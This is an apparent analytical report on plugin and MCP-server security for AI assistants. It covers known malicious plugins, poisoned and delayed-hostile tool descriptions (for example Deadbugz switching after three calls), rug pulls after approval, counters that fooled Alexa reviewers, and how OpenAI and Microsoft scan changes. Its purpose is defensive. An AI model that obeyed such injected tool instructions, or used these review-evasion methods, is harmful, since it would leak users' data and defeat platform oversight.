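| Case | Checks it had passed | When it turned hostile | Method | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | None known | After 15 clean versions | Extra code in the package | 1,643 downloads |
| Deadbugz | None known | After three calls | Text aimed at the model | No known victims |
| Fake Claude Code plugins | Three automated scans, for one copy | From publication | Hidden Windows program | 487 repositories |
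| Copied skills on skills.sh | None known | After people had installed them | Text aimed at the model | 1.7 million installs of one family |
| "Plus 5.6" custom GPT | None known | From publication | False message to the user | Two confirmed infections |
| Urban VPN Proxy and related extensions | Google or Microsoft badges for most | Through an update | Copying from the web page | Over 8 million users |
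| Two imitation AI sidebars | Google badge for one | Unknown | Copying from the web page | Over 900,000 users |

Four of the seven cases started out harmless. A review on the day of publication would have found nothing wrong with postmark-mcp, the copied skills or Urban VPN Proxy. For Deadbugz, the result would have depended on whether the reviewer read the code. Honest plugins also change after approval, so a change is a reason to review the plugin again, not proof of an attack.

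Most of the cases involved getting past ordinary computer security rather than the protections around the model. postmark-mcp and the fake Claude Code plugins ran code with the user's permissions, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped them. The usual defences against malicious software, such as checking who published a package and limiting what it can do on the computer, matter more here.

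The "Plus 5.6" GPT got past OpenAI's protections for a time, delivering a false message and a dangerous link to users on OpenAI's own site. Deadbugz and the copied skills were designed to overcome the model's trained behaviour, but there is no confirmed case of a victim's model obeying either. ZombieAgent made ChatGPT leak data, but only in a demonstration by researchers.

### Why these cases don't give a rate of harm

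Calculating a rate of harm would require the number of people harmed and the number who used plugins over the same period. Both numbers aren't available for any of these cases, and for most, neither is. Researchers counted what they could see, such as downloads, repositories, installs or users of an extension. These counts can overstate the number of people harmed, because one person can install several skills from the same family, and many of Urban VPN's 8 million users may never have opened an AI assistant.

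The share of listings found to be malicious depends on what researchers count and when. Koi Security first reported that 12% of skills on the ClawHub marketplace were malicious. Its later update put the count at 824 of more than 10,700 by 16 February, or just under 8%. Snyk examined 3,984 ClawHub skills and confirmed hostile instructions in 76, or 1.9%. It also reported that 37% had some kind of security problem, which includes honest mistakes. Even an accurate share would not show how many people used the malicious skills, and the damage depends partly on that number.

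The published cases aren't a random sample of plugins either. Nearly all of them come from companies that sell security products, which have a commercial reason to look for attacks and publish alarming totals. Their technical findings can still be correct, and OSV's record supports Koi's account of postmark-mcp. But these companies mostly examine public code and seldom publish searches that found nothing.

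Other cases have probably gone unnoticed. Emails sent through postmark-mcp still arrived, and recipients could not see the blind copy. Users could have found it in their email logs, but had no particular reason to check them.

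## Why does approval before publication not settle the matter?

A review before publication examines a plugin at one moment. The developer can later change the plugin's tool descriptions, permissions and server code. The server can also behave differently for a reviewer than for ordinary users. Over about six weeks in 2026, 37% of the plugins in the ChatGPT and Claude directories changed in some way, though most of these changes were probably ordinary product development.

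### What can change after approval

Drift is any change in a plugin's tools, descriptions, permissions or server address after approval, whether harmless or hostile. A rug pull is hostile drift: the plugin behaves well until people trust it, and then it changes. Shen and colleagues list five forms:

- The developer replaces a harmless tool description with a poisoned one.
- The server address changes from a trusted domain to one that an attacker controls.
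- The developer adds a back door to the server's code and leaves the tools looking the same.
- A software library that the plugin relies on turns malicious.
- Many small changes, none of them alarming, add up to a harmful plugin.

A platform can detect a new description or address by comparing the plugin with the approved version. It can't detect a back door this way, because the tool list stays the same. It can detect gradual changes only by comparing the plugin with the approved version, because a comparison with the previous day's version would show one harmless edit at a time.

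Shen and colleagues point out that the MCP standard has no built-in way to verify that a tool definition is still the one somebody approved. In March 2026 they also wrote that the programs connecting to MCP servers did not alert users when a definition changed.

A plugin can also start behaving maliciously after a review without any change to its code, if the code waits for a certain number of calls, as it did in Deadbugz.

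### Changes in the ChatGPT and Claude directories

The most direct measurement of changes to published plugins comes from PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of such changes. It tracked 2,517 plugins on ChatGPT and Claude from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found changes in 931. Developers added 1,686 tools to plugins that were already live, rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and altered the input fields of 664 tools.

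Changes that clearly widened a plugin's powers were rarer. PromptArmor counted 86 new permission scopes, the separate rights that a plugin requests when a user signs in. It also found that 21 previously read-only plugins had gained tools to create, edit or delete data. Another 50 plugins changed their server address. In 12 cases an existing tool was reclassified from read-only to writing, which could mean that the tool gained a power or that somebody corrected its label.

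At the start of the study, Dropbox's plugin had eight tools, three of which could write. By the end it had 24, of which ten could write and four carried a "destructive" label. It also went from listing no permission scopes to listing eight, and it began to send general instructions to the model. A file-storage company has obvious commercial reasons for these changes, but if a customer had approved the plugin in May because none of its tools had a destructive label, that approval would have been out of date by July.

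PromptArmor does not say that it excluded minor edits, so a corrected spelling mistake may count as much as a new ability to delete files. It also saw only what the plugins published, not the code on their servers. Its figure of one change every nine minutes covers both directories combined, and a single plugin changes far less often.

The 37% figure may understate the share of plugins that change over a full six weeks. PromptArmor counted 1,442 plugins in the two directories in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so many of the 2,517 tracked plugins probably joined partway through and had less time to change.

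### From six weeks to half a year

Suppose a company reviews its plugins twice a year, and every plugin has the same 37% chance of changing in any six weeks. After six weeks, 63% would be unchanged, and after twelve, 63% of those, or about 40% of the total, would be unchanged. The 26 weeks between reviews contain about 4.33 six-week periods, so the unchanged share would be 0.63 to the power of 4.33, or about 14%. About 86% of the plugins would therefore have changed by the next review.

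This is too high, because some plugins change much more often than others. Suppose 40% of plugins have a 90% chance of changing in any six weeks, and the other 60% have a 1 in 60 chance. After six weeks, 37% of all plugins have again changed. But by then nearly all of the first group have changed, and the second group changes so rarely that the total reaches only about 44% after 26 weeks.

The same holds for any mixture of plugins that change often and plugins that rarely change. If *q* is one plugin's chance of changing in six weeks and *k* is the number of six-week periods, the unchanged share is the average of (1 − *q*)^*k* over all plugins. When *k* is greater than 1, this average is never smaller than (1 − average *q*)^*k*, the unchanged share if every plugin had the same chance of changing. So if each plugin's chance stays constant, at most 86% will have changed. The lower limit is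 the 37% that had already changed after six weeks.

PromptArmor's figures suggest that the number of changes varies widely between plugins. Datadog's plugin made 310 changes and Zscaler's 185, while 63% of plugins made none. The 18 plugins at the top of its list made 1,898 changes, more than a quarter of the roughly 6,700 that a rate of one every nine minutes would produce in six weeks.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured how inaccurate this kind of projection can be. It used 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry, a public list of MCP servers, taken over 89 days from 30 April to 28 July 2026 and covering 19,099 servers. On a typical day, 1.47% of the entries changed. The table compares a projection from that rate with the share that had actually changed.

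| Period | Projected from the daily rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% |

About three-quarters of the servers that Bharti could follow for long enough never changed, and the most active 5% made 61% of all changes.

The projection from PromptArmor's figure should be less wrong than these, because a daily rate counts the same busy server repeatedly, whereas the 37% counts each plugin once. A fairer comparison projects the measured 30-day share of 11.9% to 89 days, which gives about 31%. This is still well above the measured 19.1%, although the 89-day measurement relies on a fairly small group of early servers. The true half-year figure for ChatGPT and Claude plugins is probably well below 86%, but neither study supports a precise estimate.

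### Silent changes in the public registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or server address between versions.

Of the 8,900 servers, 40.6% had made at least one "silent" change, meaning that the names and identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Any rewritten description counts as silent, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. These percentages also leave out servers with a single version; across the whole registry, about 17% of servers had made a silent change.

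Some servers keep their name but move their address to a different host, which is more worrying. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers (4.2%) had done this. Most had probably switched to another hosting company, but a takeover by an attacker would look the same to the registry and to any program already using the server.

Of the servers that changed at all, at least half first changed on the day they appeared (the median time to the first change was zero days). Bharti similarly found that servers change most in their first weeks. Developers presumably notice mistakes as soon as they publish. A review on the first day may therefore describe a version that almost nobody uses.

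Kraishan also ran an automated scanner over the code of 14,353 servers. The odds of a serious security finding were 2.96 times as high for servers with silent changes as for those without. For example, if 10% of servers without silent changes had such a finding, about 25% of servers with them would.

But the scanner was often wrong. Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand and judged 56% of them to be real overall. That share ranged from 93% for loosely specified software dependencies to 17% for code that might let an outsider run commands. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

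The odds ratio of 2.96 uses the uncorrected findings and doesn't adjust for the amount of code, even though larger programs give the scanner more to flag. Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that the changes were hostile. Kraishan suggests that frequent changes and weak security are both signs of an immature project, which is plausible because the median server in the registry has one star on GitHub.

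Neither Kraishan nor Bharti could measure changes in tool descriptions, because the registry doesn't record them. It has only a summary of each server, of at most 100 characters. Kraishan's scanner searched the public code for poisoned descriptions and found none, but it would have missed disguised ones.

### Why developers change their plugins

Public development records provide some evidence of why plugins drift. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 77,773 changes to Claude Code plugins in 1,926 public repositories. About 86% of the changes were ordinary development work: new features (39.6%), fixes (25.8%), and routine upkeep such as new version numbers (21.0%).

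The study did not measure malice, so it can't provide a rate of hostile changes. About two-thirds of the initial labels came from the developers, and an attacker could easily label a back door as a bug fix. The sample also leaves out repositories with fewer than ten stars. It covers files that people install, whereas much of a hosted plugin's code is on its developer's server. Even so, hosted plugins probably change mainly for the same reasons.

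The labels also don't reliably show which changes need a review. Of 8,007 changes first classified as documentation, only 16% were documentation for people. Most of the others changed instructions that Claude reads when it uses the plugin, so a reviewer who skipped "documentation" updates would have missed thousands of changes that could affect the model's behaviour.

The workload is also growing. Hereiz and colleagues counted 2,923 changes in October 2025, when the plugins launched, and 25,618 in March 2026. Claude helped write about a third of all the changes in the study.

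### The precedent of Alexa skills

Amazon faced a similar problem with skills, the apps that outside developers write for its voice assistant, Alexa. Developers can run these apps on their own servers. Amazon certifies each skill before publication and again if the developer changes the list of things users can ask it, but not if the developer changes the code on the server.

Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, tested Amazon's initial certification of Alexa skills. Between April 2019 and July 2020 they submitted 234 skills that deliberately broke Amazon's rules, for instance by collecting personal information from children. Amazon approved 193 at the first attempt. The researchers then added a counter to the 41 rejected skills so that the forbidden response appeared only after several sessions. All 41 eventually passed, most of them on the second submission.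 The reviewers had normally tried fewer than three responses per skill.

Google's review of similar apps for its own assistant was stricter. It approved 148 of 381 and never approved the rest, even when the researchers used the same counter. Review before publication can therefore stop many bad submissions, even from people trying to evade it.

*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which the researchers changed an Alexa skill after Amazon had approved it. The skill planned trips and did not ask for a phone number during certification. Once Amazon had published it, the researchers changed their server's code so that the skill asked users for their number, supposedly to text them the itinerary. Amazon did not check whether the server's responses had changed. The researchers collected no user data.

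Amazon told Threatpost that it had systems to continually monitor live skills for malicious behaviour. Le, Zhao and colleagues later investigated that monitoring in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?* (2024). They found that Amazon tested recently approved skills from time to time during a limited period, in patterns a developer could learn. Their own test skills changed behaviour without Amazon detecting it.

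One of those skills was a number-guessing game, which had a legitimate reason to accept numbers, so its developer could later use the same input to collect phone numbers. Plugins have the same weakness in their free-text fields, because a developer can start using an approved field for a new purpose without changing the tool list.

Skills from honest developers can also return harmful content after approval. In *Alexa, Is Dynamic Content Safe?*, McClaran, Walker and colleagues (2025) examined 10,407 skills and found that 34% used content that could change without a new submission, such as news or schedules. They found harmful or privacy-invading content linked to this changeable content in 7% of conversations. They identified changeable content from the skills' responses and did not compare those responses over time, so the 34% is an estimate of how many skills had content that could change.

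*When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that certification is "effectively" voluntary because developers can change their code after approval without telling anyone. That is right about developers who intend to cheat, but too strong for careless ones. *SkillScanner* (2023) describes 14 Alexa skills whose public code lacked a privacy policy or had an invalid name. The published versions had neither fault, possibly because Amazon had refused to certify the skills until the developers fixed these faults.

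Alexa is an imperfect comparison because a skill speaks to the user through Alexa's voice, while a plugin's response usually goes to a model, which may not act on a suspicious request. The Alexa studies are most relevant to hidden server code, where the two systems are much alike, and less relevant to tool descriptions, which the platform can read at any time.

### How long a hostile change stays undetected

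The benefit of repeated checks depends on how often they happen and how good they are. Suppose a platform scans a plugin every *T* days and each scan has a chance *p* of catching a hostile change. If the change happens at a random time, the next scan comes *T*/2 days later on average. It takes 1/*p* scans on average to catch the change, and each scan after the first adds *T* days. The change therefore goes undetected for an average of *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) days, which simplifies to *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

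| Days between scans (*T*) | Chance that a scan catches the change (*p*) | Mean exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 days |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9.5 days |
| 30 | 0.9 | 18 days |
| 365 | 0.9 | 223 days |
| 365 | 1 | 182.5 days |

A daily scan that misses half of all hostile changes leaves users exposed for 1.5 days on average, while an annual review that catches 90% leaves them exposed for 223 days. Even a perfect annual review would take half a year on average to catch a change. This is the best argument for frequent automatic checks, such as OpenAI's daily scans.

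The formula assumes that each daily scan has an independent chance of catching a change. In practice, an automatic scan may miss the same change every day. Suppose a daily scan always catches half of all hostile changes and always misses the rest. The average value of *p* is 0.5, so the formula gives 1.5 days. But the changes it catches last half a day on average, and the others last until somebody discovers them in another way.

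Changes on a plugin's server often cannot be seen from outside. If the server starts copying requests to a second company, scanning its tool list every hour instead of every day would not detect the change.

Regular scans can also miss very short attacks. A hijacked release of a software package may be online for only minutes or hours, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026). If a hostile version is available for one hour, a daily scan has about a 4% chance of running during that hour. Even when a scan finds a problem, users remain exposed until somebody acts on the finding. The Alexa skill "Praise Me" still asked users for personal data more than two years after researchers reported it, according to *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On*.

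### Whether monitoring matters more than review

Monitoring matters more than review before publication for things that change often and that the platform can see, mainly tool descriptions and permissions, because a one-time check of these quickly goes out of date. Review matters more for facts that change slowly and for plugins that are harmful from the start.

The identity of a plugin's developer tends to change slowly. If a reviewer establishes that Dropbox runs the Dropbox plugin, that will probably still be true after the plugin adds another 16 tools. Scanning descriptions can't establish who runs a plugin, because a copy can use the same text as the original. But reviewers have to check the developer's identity for approval to confirm it. Lentzsch and colleagues published Alexa skills under the names Microsoft, Samsung and Ring, and Amazon objected only when they tried to use the name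 Philips.

Monitoring for changes also misses a plugin that was harmful from the start. The fake Claude Code plugins contained their hidden program when they were published, so comparing them with the original version would have found nothing. Even when monitoring works, it finds the problem after people have started using the plugin, and a single request may already have exposed a confidential document. Only a check before publication can prevent that.

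The number of harmless changes also makes hostile ones hard to find. Suppose that one of the 931 changed plugins in PromptArmor's study had turned hostile, and that an automatic check wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Someone would have to examine about 47 false alarms to find the one attack. Any monitoring system will have this problem as long as hostile changes are rare.

One way to reduce the work is to concentrate on plugins that have changed a lot before. PromptArmor suggests using past volatility as a guide to future risk. In the registry data, Bharti found that servers that had changed their description in the first half of the study were 4.8 times as likely as other servers to do so in the second half. But the 5% of servers with the most earlier description changes included only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

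The selection missed so many because only 5% of servers had any earlier description change to go by, and about half of the servers that changed were new and had no history. Bharti therefore advises auditors to store a hash of each description, a short digital fingerprint that changes with the text, and to check the server again whenever the hash changes. Regular checks of the whole registry would cover the rest.

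Checking each changed description would have meant about 39 checks a day for about 19,000 servers. Checking every server weekly would add about 2,700 checks a day, and checking monthly would add about 630. These figures are for the registry's short summaries. Tool descriptions seem to change much more often, since PromptArmor's count works out to about 27 rewrites a day among far fewer plugins.

Monitoring systems can also be out of date. Bharti's scanner had 18,543 current verdicts on registry descriptions, and 747 of them (4%) referred to text that was no longer published. In about half of those cases, the text was already obsolete when the scanner judged it, because the scanner was using an old copy of the registry.

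A platform could avoid some of these problems by requiring a new review for every change, but this would be slow for honest developers. In *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (2023), one developer reported that Amazon's certification sometimes took a day or two and sometimes two weeks. A changed skill might also need a separate submission in each country. If plugins worked this way, fixes would wait in the same queue as new features, and users would keep the faulty version in the meantime.

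### Freezing a version

Another option is to stop a plugin from changing. This works best for plugins that run on the user's own computer, because the user has a copy of the code. But choosing a fixed version number is not enough. Help Net Security describes a test by the network security company Corelight in which a plugin server pinned to one release ran with 15 sets of supporting packages in five weeks. The program that started the server installed the chosen release but fetched new versions of the packages that release relied on. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handled encryption.

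Corelight then froze five servers and all their supporting packages. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time.

Freezing software also preserves its faults. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages, some of them important for security, were already older than the versions it would otherwise have received. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) gives an example of the danger. The security company Glow found four serious flaws in a set of sample servers that their maintainers had abandoned in May 2025. One flaw could let an attacker use prompt injection to run any command on the user's computer.

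The maintainers don't plan to fix it, but people still install the servers, often because an AI coding assistant learned the old name from its training data. The abandoned packages that Glow counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Nobody has yet reported an attack that used the flaws. Somebody therefore has to watch for newly discovered faults and update the frozen copy, which is again a form of monitoring.

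Users can't freeze a hosted plugin in this way, because the developer controls the copy that runs. A platform can store the approved tool descriptions and refuse to load new ones until somebody has checked them. Kraishan also recommends that programs remember a server's address and warn the user if it moves to another host. Both measures would stop some rug pulls, but the developer could still change how the server handles each request.

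## What do model providers check, and when?

As of November 2026, OpenAI checks a plugin before listing it in the ChatGPT directory and then scans its tool descriptions every day. A changed description goes live only if it passes automated checks, and OpenAI's review team normally sees the change only if the developer appeals. Changes to the code on the plugin server need no approval. For custom plugins, OpenAI leaves the vetting to the user or company that connects them.

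### How OpenAI's rules on changes developed

In the 2023 plugin store, a plugin had two main files. The manifest held its name and general details, and an API description listed the operations that ChatGPT could call. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted by a developer in the forum thread *Process for updating plugins*, if a plugin's manifest changed, OpenAI would remove the plugin from the store until its developer resubmitted it. But ChatGPT fetched the API description again with every request, so changes to that file reached users immediately. A developer could therefore change the description of an operation that the model read without a new review.

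Developers weren't sure this was the rule. In another thread, *Do changes to openapi.yaml and API routes require resubmission*, several people asked whether a changed API description also needed a review, and nobody from OpenAI answered.

By 2026 OpenAI had closed this gap by storing a copy of each plugin's tool descriptions when it reviewed them. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez had reworded one description and could not get ChatGPT to use the new text. In a support reply, Mark G. explained that ChatGPT was using a "reviewed snapshot". To change a description or add a tool, the developer had to scan the server again, submit a new version for review and publish it after approval.

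OpenAI loosened the rule for interfaces first. It originally stored each widget's code too, but *Widget updates no longer require an update submission* announced that developers could change widgets without a new review. ChatGPT could still display the old version for some hours because it kept temporary copies to save time.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Submit plugins* still described reviews of plugin snapshots. By November, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* described daily scans and the automatic release of changes that pass. The date of the switch is unclear, because OpenAI's changelog for plugin interfaces doesn't mention it and has no entries after August. In October, OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* already mentioned an automated review with a right of appeal, so part of the new procedure may have been in place by then.

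The table shows what happened under each set of rules when a developer changed a published plugin.

| What changed | 2023 store | Snapshot rule | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing details | Removal until resubmission | New version and review | New version and review |
| Tool descriptions | Live at once | New version and review | Live after automated checks |
| Skills | Not applicable | New version and review | New version and review |
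| Content of the interface | Not applicable | New review at first, later live within hours | Live within about an hour |
| Server code | Live at once | Live at once | Live at once |

PromptArmor counted plugins that changed in May and June 2026. If OpenAI applied the snapshot rule consistently, any new tool descriptions on ChatGPT in that count had passed another review before they reached users' models. The published totals combine ChatGPT with Claude, so they don't show how many of the changes this applies to.

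### Submitting a plugin, step by step

A developer who wants to list a hosted plugin in the ChatGPT directory now goes through six steps:

1. The developer proves their identity to OpenAI as an individual or a business. The directory displays the verified name.
2. They upload a package with the listing details, the server's address and any skills. Automated checks examine the listing and the skills.
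3. They place a code from OpenAI at a set address on the server's domain, which shows that they control the domain.
4. OpenAI connects to the server and scans its tools. The scan copies their names, descriptions, input fields and labels, along with the server's general instructions and the list of domains that the interface may contact.
5. The developer supplies a test account with sample data, a video of the plugin in use, and eight test cases. In five of these the plugin should act, and in three it should not.
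6. The review team considers the submission and emails its decision. After approval, the developer chooses when to publish.

The first and third steps establish who runs the plugin. For example, they would make it hard for a stranger to list a copy of Postmark's plugin under Postmark's name. However, a developer with a verified name can still be dishonest.

The second and fourth steps check metadata, which is what the developer says about the plugin, while the test cases check how it behaves. For a positive case, the developer writes a prompt and states which tools should run and what result the reviewer should see. For a negative case, they write a prompt that the plugin should not carry out. OpenAI's examples for an imaginary notes plugin are prompts to transfer $100, delete all the user's notes, and show notes from a workspace the user can't access.

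The negative cases test whether a plugin stays within its purpose, which is only a small part of security. A notes plugin without a payment tool can't transfer money, even if its developer is hostile. A server could pass all eight tests while secretly keeping a copy of every note.

Reviewers look at some of the data plugins return. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists common reasons for rejecting a plugin, including returning personal data that its privacy policy doesn't mention, failing test cases, and using labels that don't fit what a tool does, such as "read-only" on a tool that sends email. To find these faults, a person or program must compare the plugin's behaviour with its description.

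The developer also writes the test cases and creates the test account, so a hostile server could behave well whenever that account signs in. In the Alexa study by Cheng and colleagues, a simple counter got past Amazon's reviewers but not Google's. How well OpenAI's review resists such tricks depends on how much its reviewers test beyond the eight cases, and OpenAI doesn't disclose that.

It is also unclear how often a person tests the plugin. One of OpenAI's guides describes a review team that tests it, while the other says only that OpenAI "may perform automated scans or manual reviews". In the 2026 forum thread *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, one developer reported being rejected for failed test cases, although the server's logs showed no sign that anyone had run them. This is a single anecdote, and the logs may have been incomplete.

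Other developers in the thread complained that rejections didn't identify the faulty tool. One had received four rejections for the same plugin and waited one to two weeks for each. Another asked whether approval would still take 60 to 90 days. The current submission portal shows automated findings for each tool, which should make the faulty one easier to identify.

Plugins that contain only skills get a lighter check. They need no test cases or video, so the main safeguard is an automated scan of the skills' text and files.

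### What happens to later changes

Suppose the developer of a restaurant plugin adds a tool that cancels bookings, rewords the description of the search tool and removes a tool that orders taxis. At the next daily scan, the taxi tool disappears from ChatGPT. The cancellation tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and the model keeps using the old search description until the new one passes. An unfinished check doesn't count as a pass. OpenAI judges each tool separately, so a problem with one doesn't delay the other.

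If OpenAI holds a change, the developer can correct it and request another scan, or appeal to the review team. Automatic updates pause during an appeal. OpenAI may also investigate a plugin after users report it, but an appeal seems to be the only routine step where a person looks at a changed tool.

Daily scans are less strict for tool descriptions than the old snapshot rule, which required a new submission for every rewording. An automated check is now enough, so developers no longer have to wait for reviewers and a corrected description can reach users in about a day. Whether the faster updates justify the less strict rule depends on how many hostile descriptions the automated checks miss, and OpenAI publishes no error rates.

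As with the snapshot, ChatGPT uses a stored description under the new procedure, so a hostile change that the check catches never reaches users. Estimates of how long users remain exposed between scans don't apply here, because they are based on changes going live before anyone examines them.

If a hostile description passes, it becomes the published version. The next scan compares the server's text with that version, so it finds no difference. OpenAI may recheck old descriptions as its filters improve, but its guides don't mention this.

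In one known attack, the Deadbugz server waited for three calls before it sent hostile tool descriptions. A scan that only reads the tool list might never trigger that change, but the attack would still fail against ChatGPT, which would go on using the harmless descriptions it had stored. The attacker would have to put the instructions in a response instead, since responses come straight from the live server.

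postmark-mcp added a hidden recipient to every email without changing the tool's description. If a hosted plugin did the same, the daily scan would have nothing to compare. OpenAI tells developers that a change to server code needs no scan or new submission as long as the plugin keeps to its published description and format. That rule is necessary for ordinary repairs, and OpenAI could not easily enforce a stricter one, because it stores the tool definitions but has no copy of the code.

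OpenAI is stricter about the server's address. A developer who wants to change domains has to submit a new plugin, which prevents an approved plugin from quietly switching to an attacker's domain. This rule doesn't help if the attacker takes over the existing domain.

### Custom plugins

OpenAI does not vet or certify custom plugins. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* makes the organisation responsible for verifying that a server is safe before publishing it to staff.

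In business workspaces, only owners and administrators can add a custom plugin, and each user then has to connect their own account. Individuals with a Plus or Pro subscription have no administrator to check a plugin for them, and can add one after switching on a setting that OpenAI's *Developer mode* calls "powerful but dangerous".

The usual moderation, domain blocking, confirmation prompts and widget sandbox still apply to custom plugins, and OpenAI monitors them for prompt injection. In business workspaces, an administrator must also approve new or changed tools before anyone can use them. This is stricter than for directory plugins, where an automated check is enough. But the administrator works for the customer and may have little experience of spotting a hostile tool description. They may also not know that a tool needs approval. OpenAI's support acknowledged in a 2026 reply to Shay-NoodleSeed,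 in *MCP App updates / notification*, that ChatGPT did not notify administrators when an app needed review.

### Settings that turn on new actions automatically

Administrators can choose which of a plugin's tools, or "actions", their staff may use. They can also decide in advance what happens when the developer adds more. ChatGPT offers three choices: enable all new actions, enable only those that read data, or disable them all until an administrator has reviewed them.

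If an administrator allows all read actions, ChatGPT selects a setting that also enables any read actions the developer adds later. If the administrator allows both read and write actions, the setting enables all new actions. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce administrative work.

By PromptArmor's count, Dropbox's plugin went from three tools that could write data to ten in about six weeks. In a workspace that had already allowed all actions, staff would get the seven additional tools without the administrator approving them.

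With this setting and the daily scans, a workspace can enable a developer's new tool once it passes OpenAI's automated checks, possibly before anyone outside the developer's company has looked at it. An administrator may not expect this. Confirmation prompts may still let the user stop the tool, depending on how the workspace has set them.

Enabling only new read actions is safer but relies on correct labels. Even a correctly labelled read action can leak data, according to PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, because a search sends the query to an outside service. PromptArmor sells monitoring of such risks, but this point follows from how searches work rather than from its data.

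Disabling new actions is the only choice that guarantees a human check, but administrators can't always do this. For some plugins, they can only allow or block the whole plugin, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

Default settings also matter because many administrators won't change them. PromptArmor reports that ChatGPT enables plugins by default in Business workspaces but not in Enterprise or Education ones, but since summer 2026, new Enterprise and Education workspaces have started with a set of popular plugins switched on. OpenAI advises administrators to review this set before giving staff access.

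### A right to monitor, but no duty

OpenAI checks plugins much more than it has promised developers it will. Under its developer terms, updated on 17 December 2025, it is "not obligated to monitor" plugins or their content, but it may review or test a plugin at any time, refuse to show its responses, and remove it for any reason. Developers promise not to hide what a plugin does when they submit it.

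So OpenAI could scan plugins weekly instead of daily, or stop scanning them, without breaking these terms. It has a reason not to, because a serious attack through the directory would damage its own product. A company that relies on the scans should treat them as a current practice that OpenAI can change, unless its own contract says otherwise. The terms are an agreement between OpenAI and developers, so they don't settle what OpenAI owes to users.

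Platforms' wide powers to remove plugins are easier to justify than the lack of a duty to check them. If a platform had to prove a violation before removing a plugin, users would stay exposed while it collected evidence. However, honest developers can lose their listing without notice and then have to appeal.

### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft is similarly moving from approval before release to automated checks afterwards. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, plugins reach users as part of an "agent", a version of Copilot set up for a particular task. Under the older system, the agent's package contains a fixed list of tools. To change even one tool's description, the developer has to resubmit the agent, and Microsoft estimates that the update takes days to weeks to reach users.

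With the newer arrangement, dynamic tool discovery, Copilot fetches the tool list from the server in each session and compares it with the last known version. Automated classifiers screen every new or changed tool for harmful content and prompt injection before it becomes available. Microsoft is introducing this first for agents it publishes, and other developers' agents will follow.

The table compares the two companies' documented procedures. The column on custom plugins refers to business workspaces.

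| | OpenAI, directory plugins | OpenAI, custom plugins | Microsoft, fixed tool list | Microsoft, dynamic discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | Identity, domain, tool scan and test cases | None by OpenAI | Store validation for outside developers | Store validation for outside developers |
| Re-review after a tool changes | Automated checks, with appeal to reviewers | Approval by an administrator | New submission and validation | Automated classifiers |
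| Runtime checks | Daily tool scan, moderation, confirmation prompts | Moderation, confirmation prompts | None on tool definitions | Tool definitions in each session |
| Power to disable | OpenAI and administrators | OpenAI and administrators | Administrators | Administrators |
| Published enforcement figures | None in the guides | None in the guides | None in the guide | None in the guide |

Microsoft's more frequent checks mainly get updates to users sooner. Both companies withhold a changed tool from the model until it passes, so a hostile description must get through the same kind of filter whether checks run daily or in every session. Microsoft says its processes "guarantee" that the assurances given at publication continue to hold. That claim is too strong, because the system relies on classifiers, which can miss an attack.

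Dynamic discovery also lets a server offer different tools to different users, for example according to their role or subscription. Honest developers can use this to show staff only the tools they are entitled to use. But an administrator who inspects the list on their own account may not see the tools that a colleague's Copilot can call. Administrators can't switch off dynamic discovery by itself, so to avoid it they have to block the whole agent.

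Anthropic reviews some plugins in its directory for quality and security but runs only automated checks on others. According to PromptArmor, organisations that use Claude can set each tool to run freely, require approval or stay blocked. If a Claude plugin publishes skills from its server, they update with the server, whereas OpenAI requires a new package and a new review before a changed skill reaches ChatGPT users.

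The official MCP registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so it can't make the comparison that OpenAI's and Microsoft's checks depend on. A platform that lists plugins from the registry has to keep its own record of what it approved.

### What outsiders can't verify

The guides from OpenAI and Microsoft describe their procedures in some detail but give no results. They don't include the number of plugins submitted, rejected or removed, or the number of changes held after a scan. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT's directory has no known malicious plugins because the checks stopped many attempts or because few people tried to submit one.

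The accuracy of the automated checks is also unknown. OpenAI shows developers the findings on their own tools and lets them appeal against false alarms. The company should therefore learn about many of its false alarms, but it won't learn from appeals about hostile tools that passed the checks.

A customer can't tell from the guides whether a person has tested a particular plugin, or which of its tools have changed since. Comparing saved tool lists would reveal changes in a plugin's published text, but not in its server code.

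## Which checks on the data streams work, and what do they cost?

The most dependable checks are fixed rules enforced by ordinary software, such as a list of permitted email recipients. A model compromised by a prompt injection can't override these rules, but they also block some legitimate tasks. Filters that look for harmful text block legitimate tasks less often, but they miss some attacks, and when attacks are rare, most of their alarms are false. No check by the platform can show what a plugin server does with data it was supposed to receive.

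### Descriptions: fingerprints and signatures

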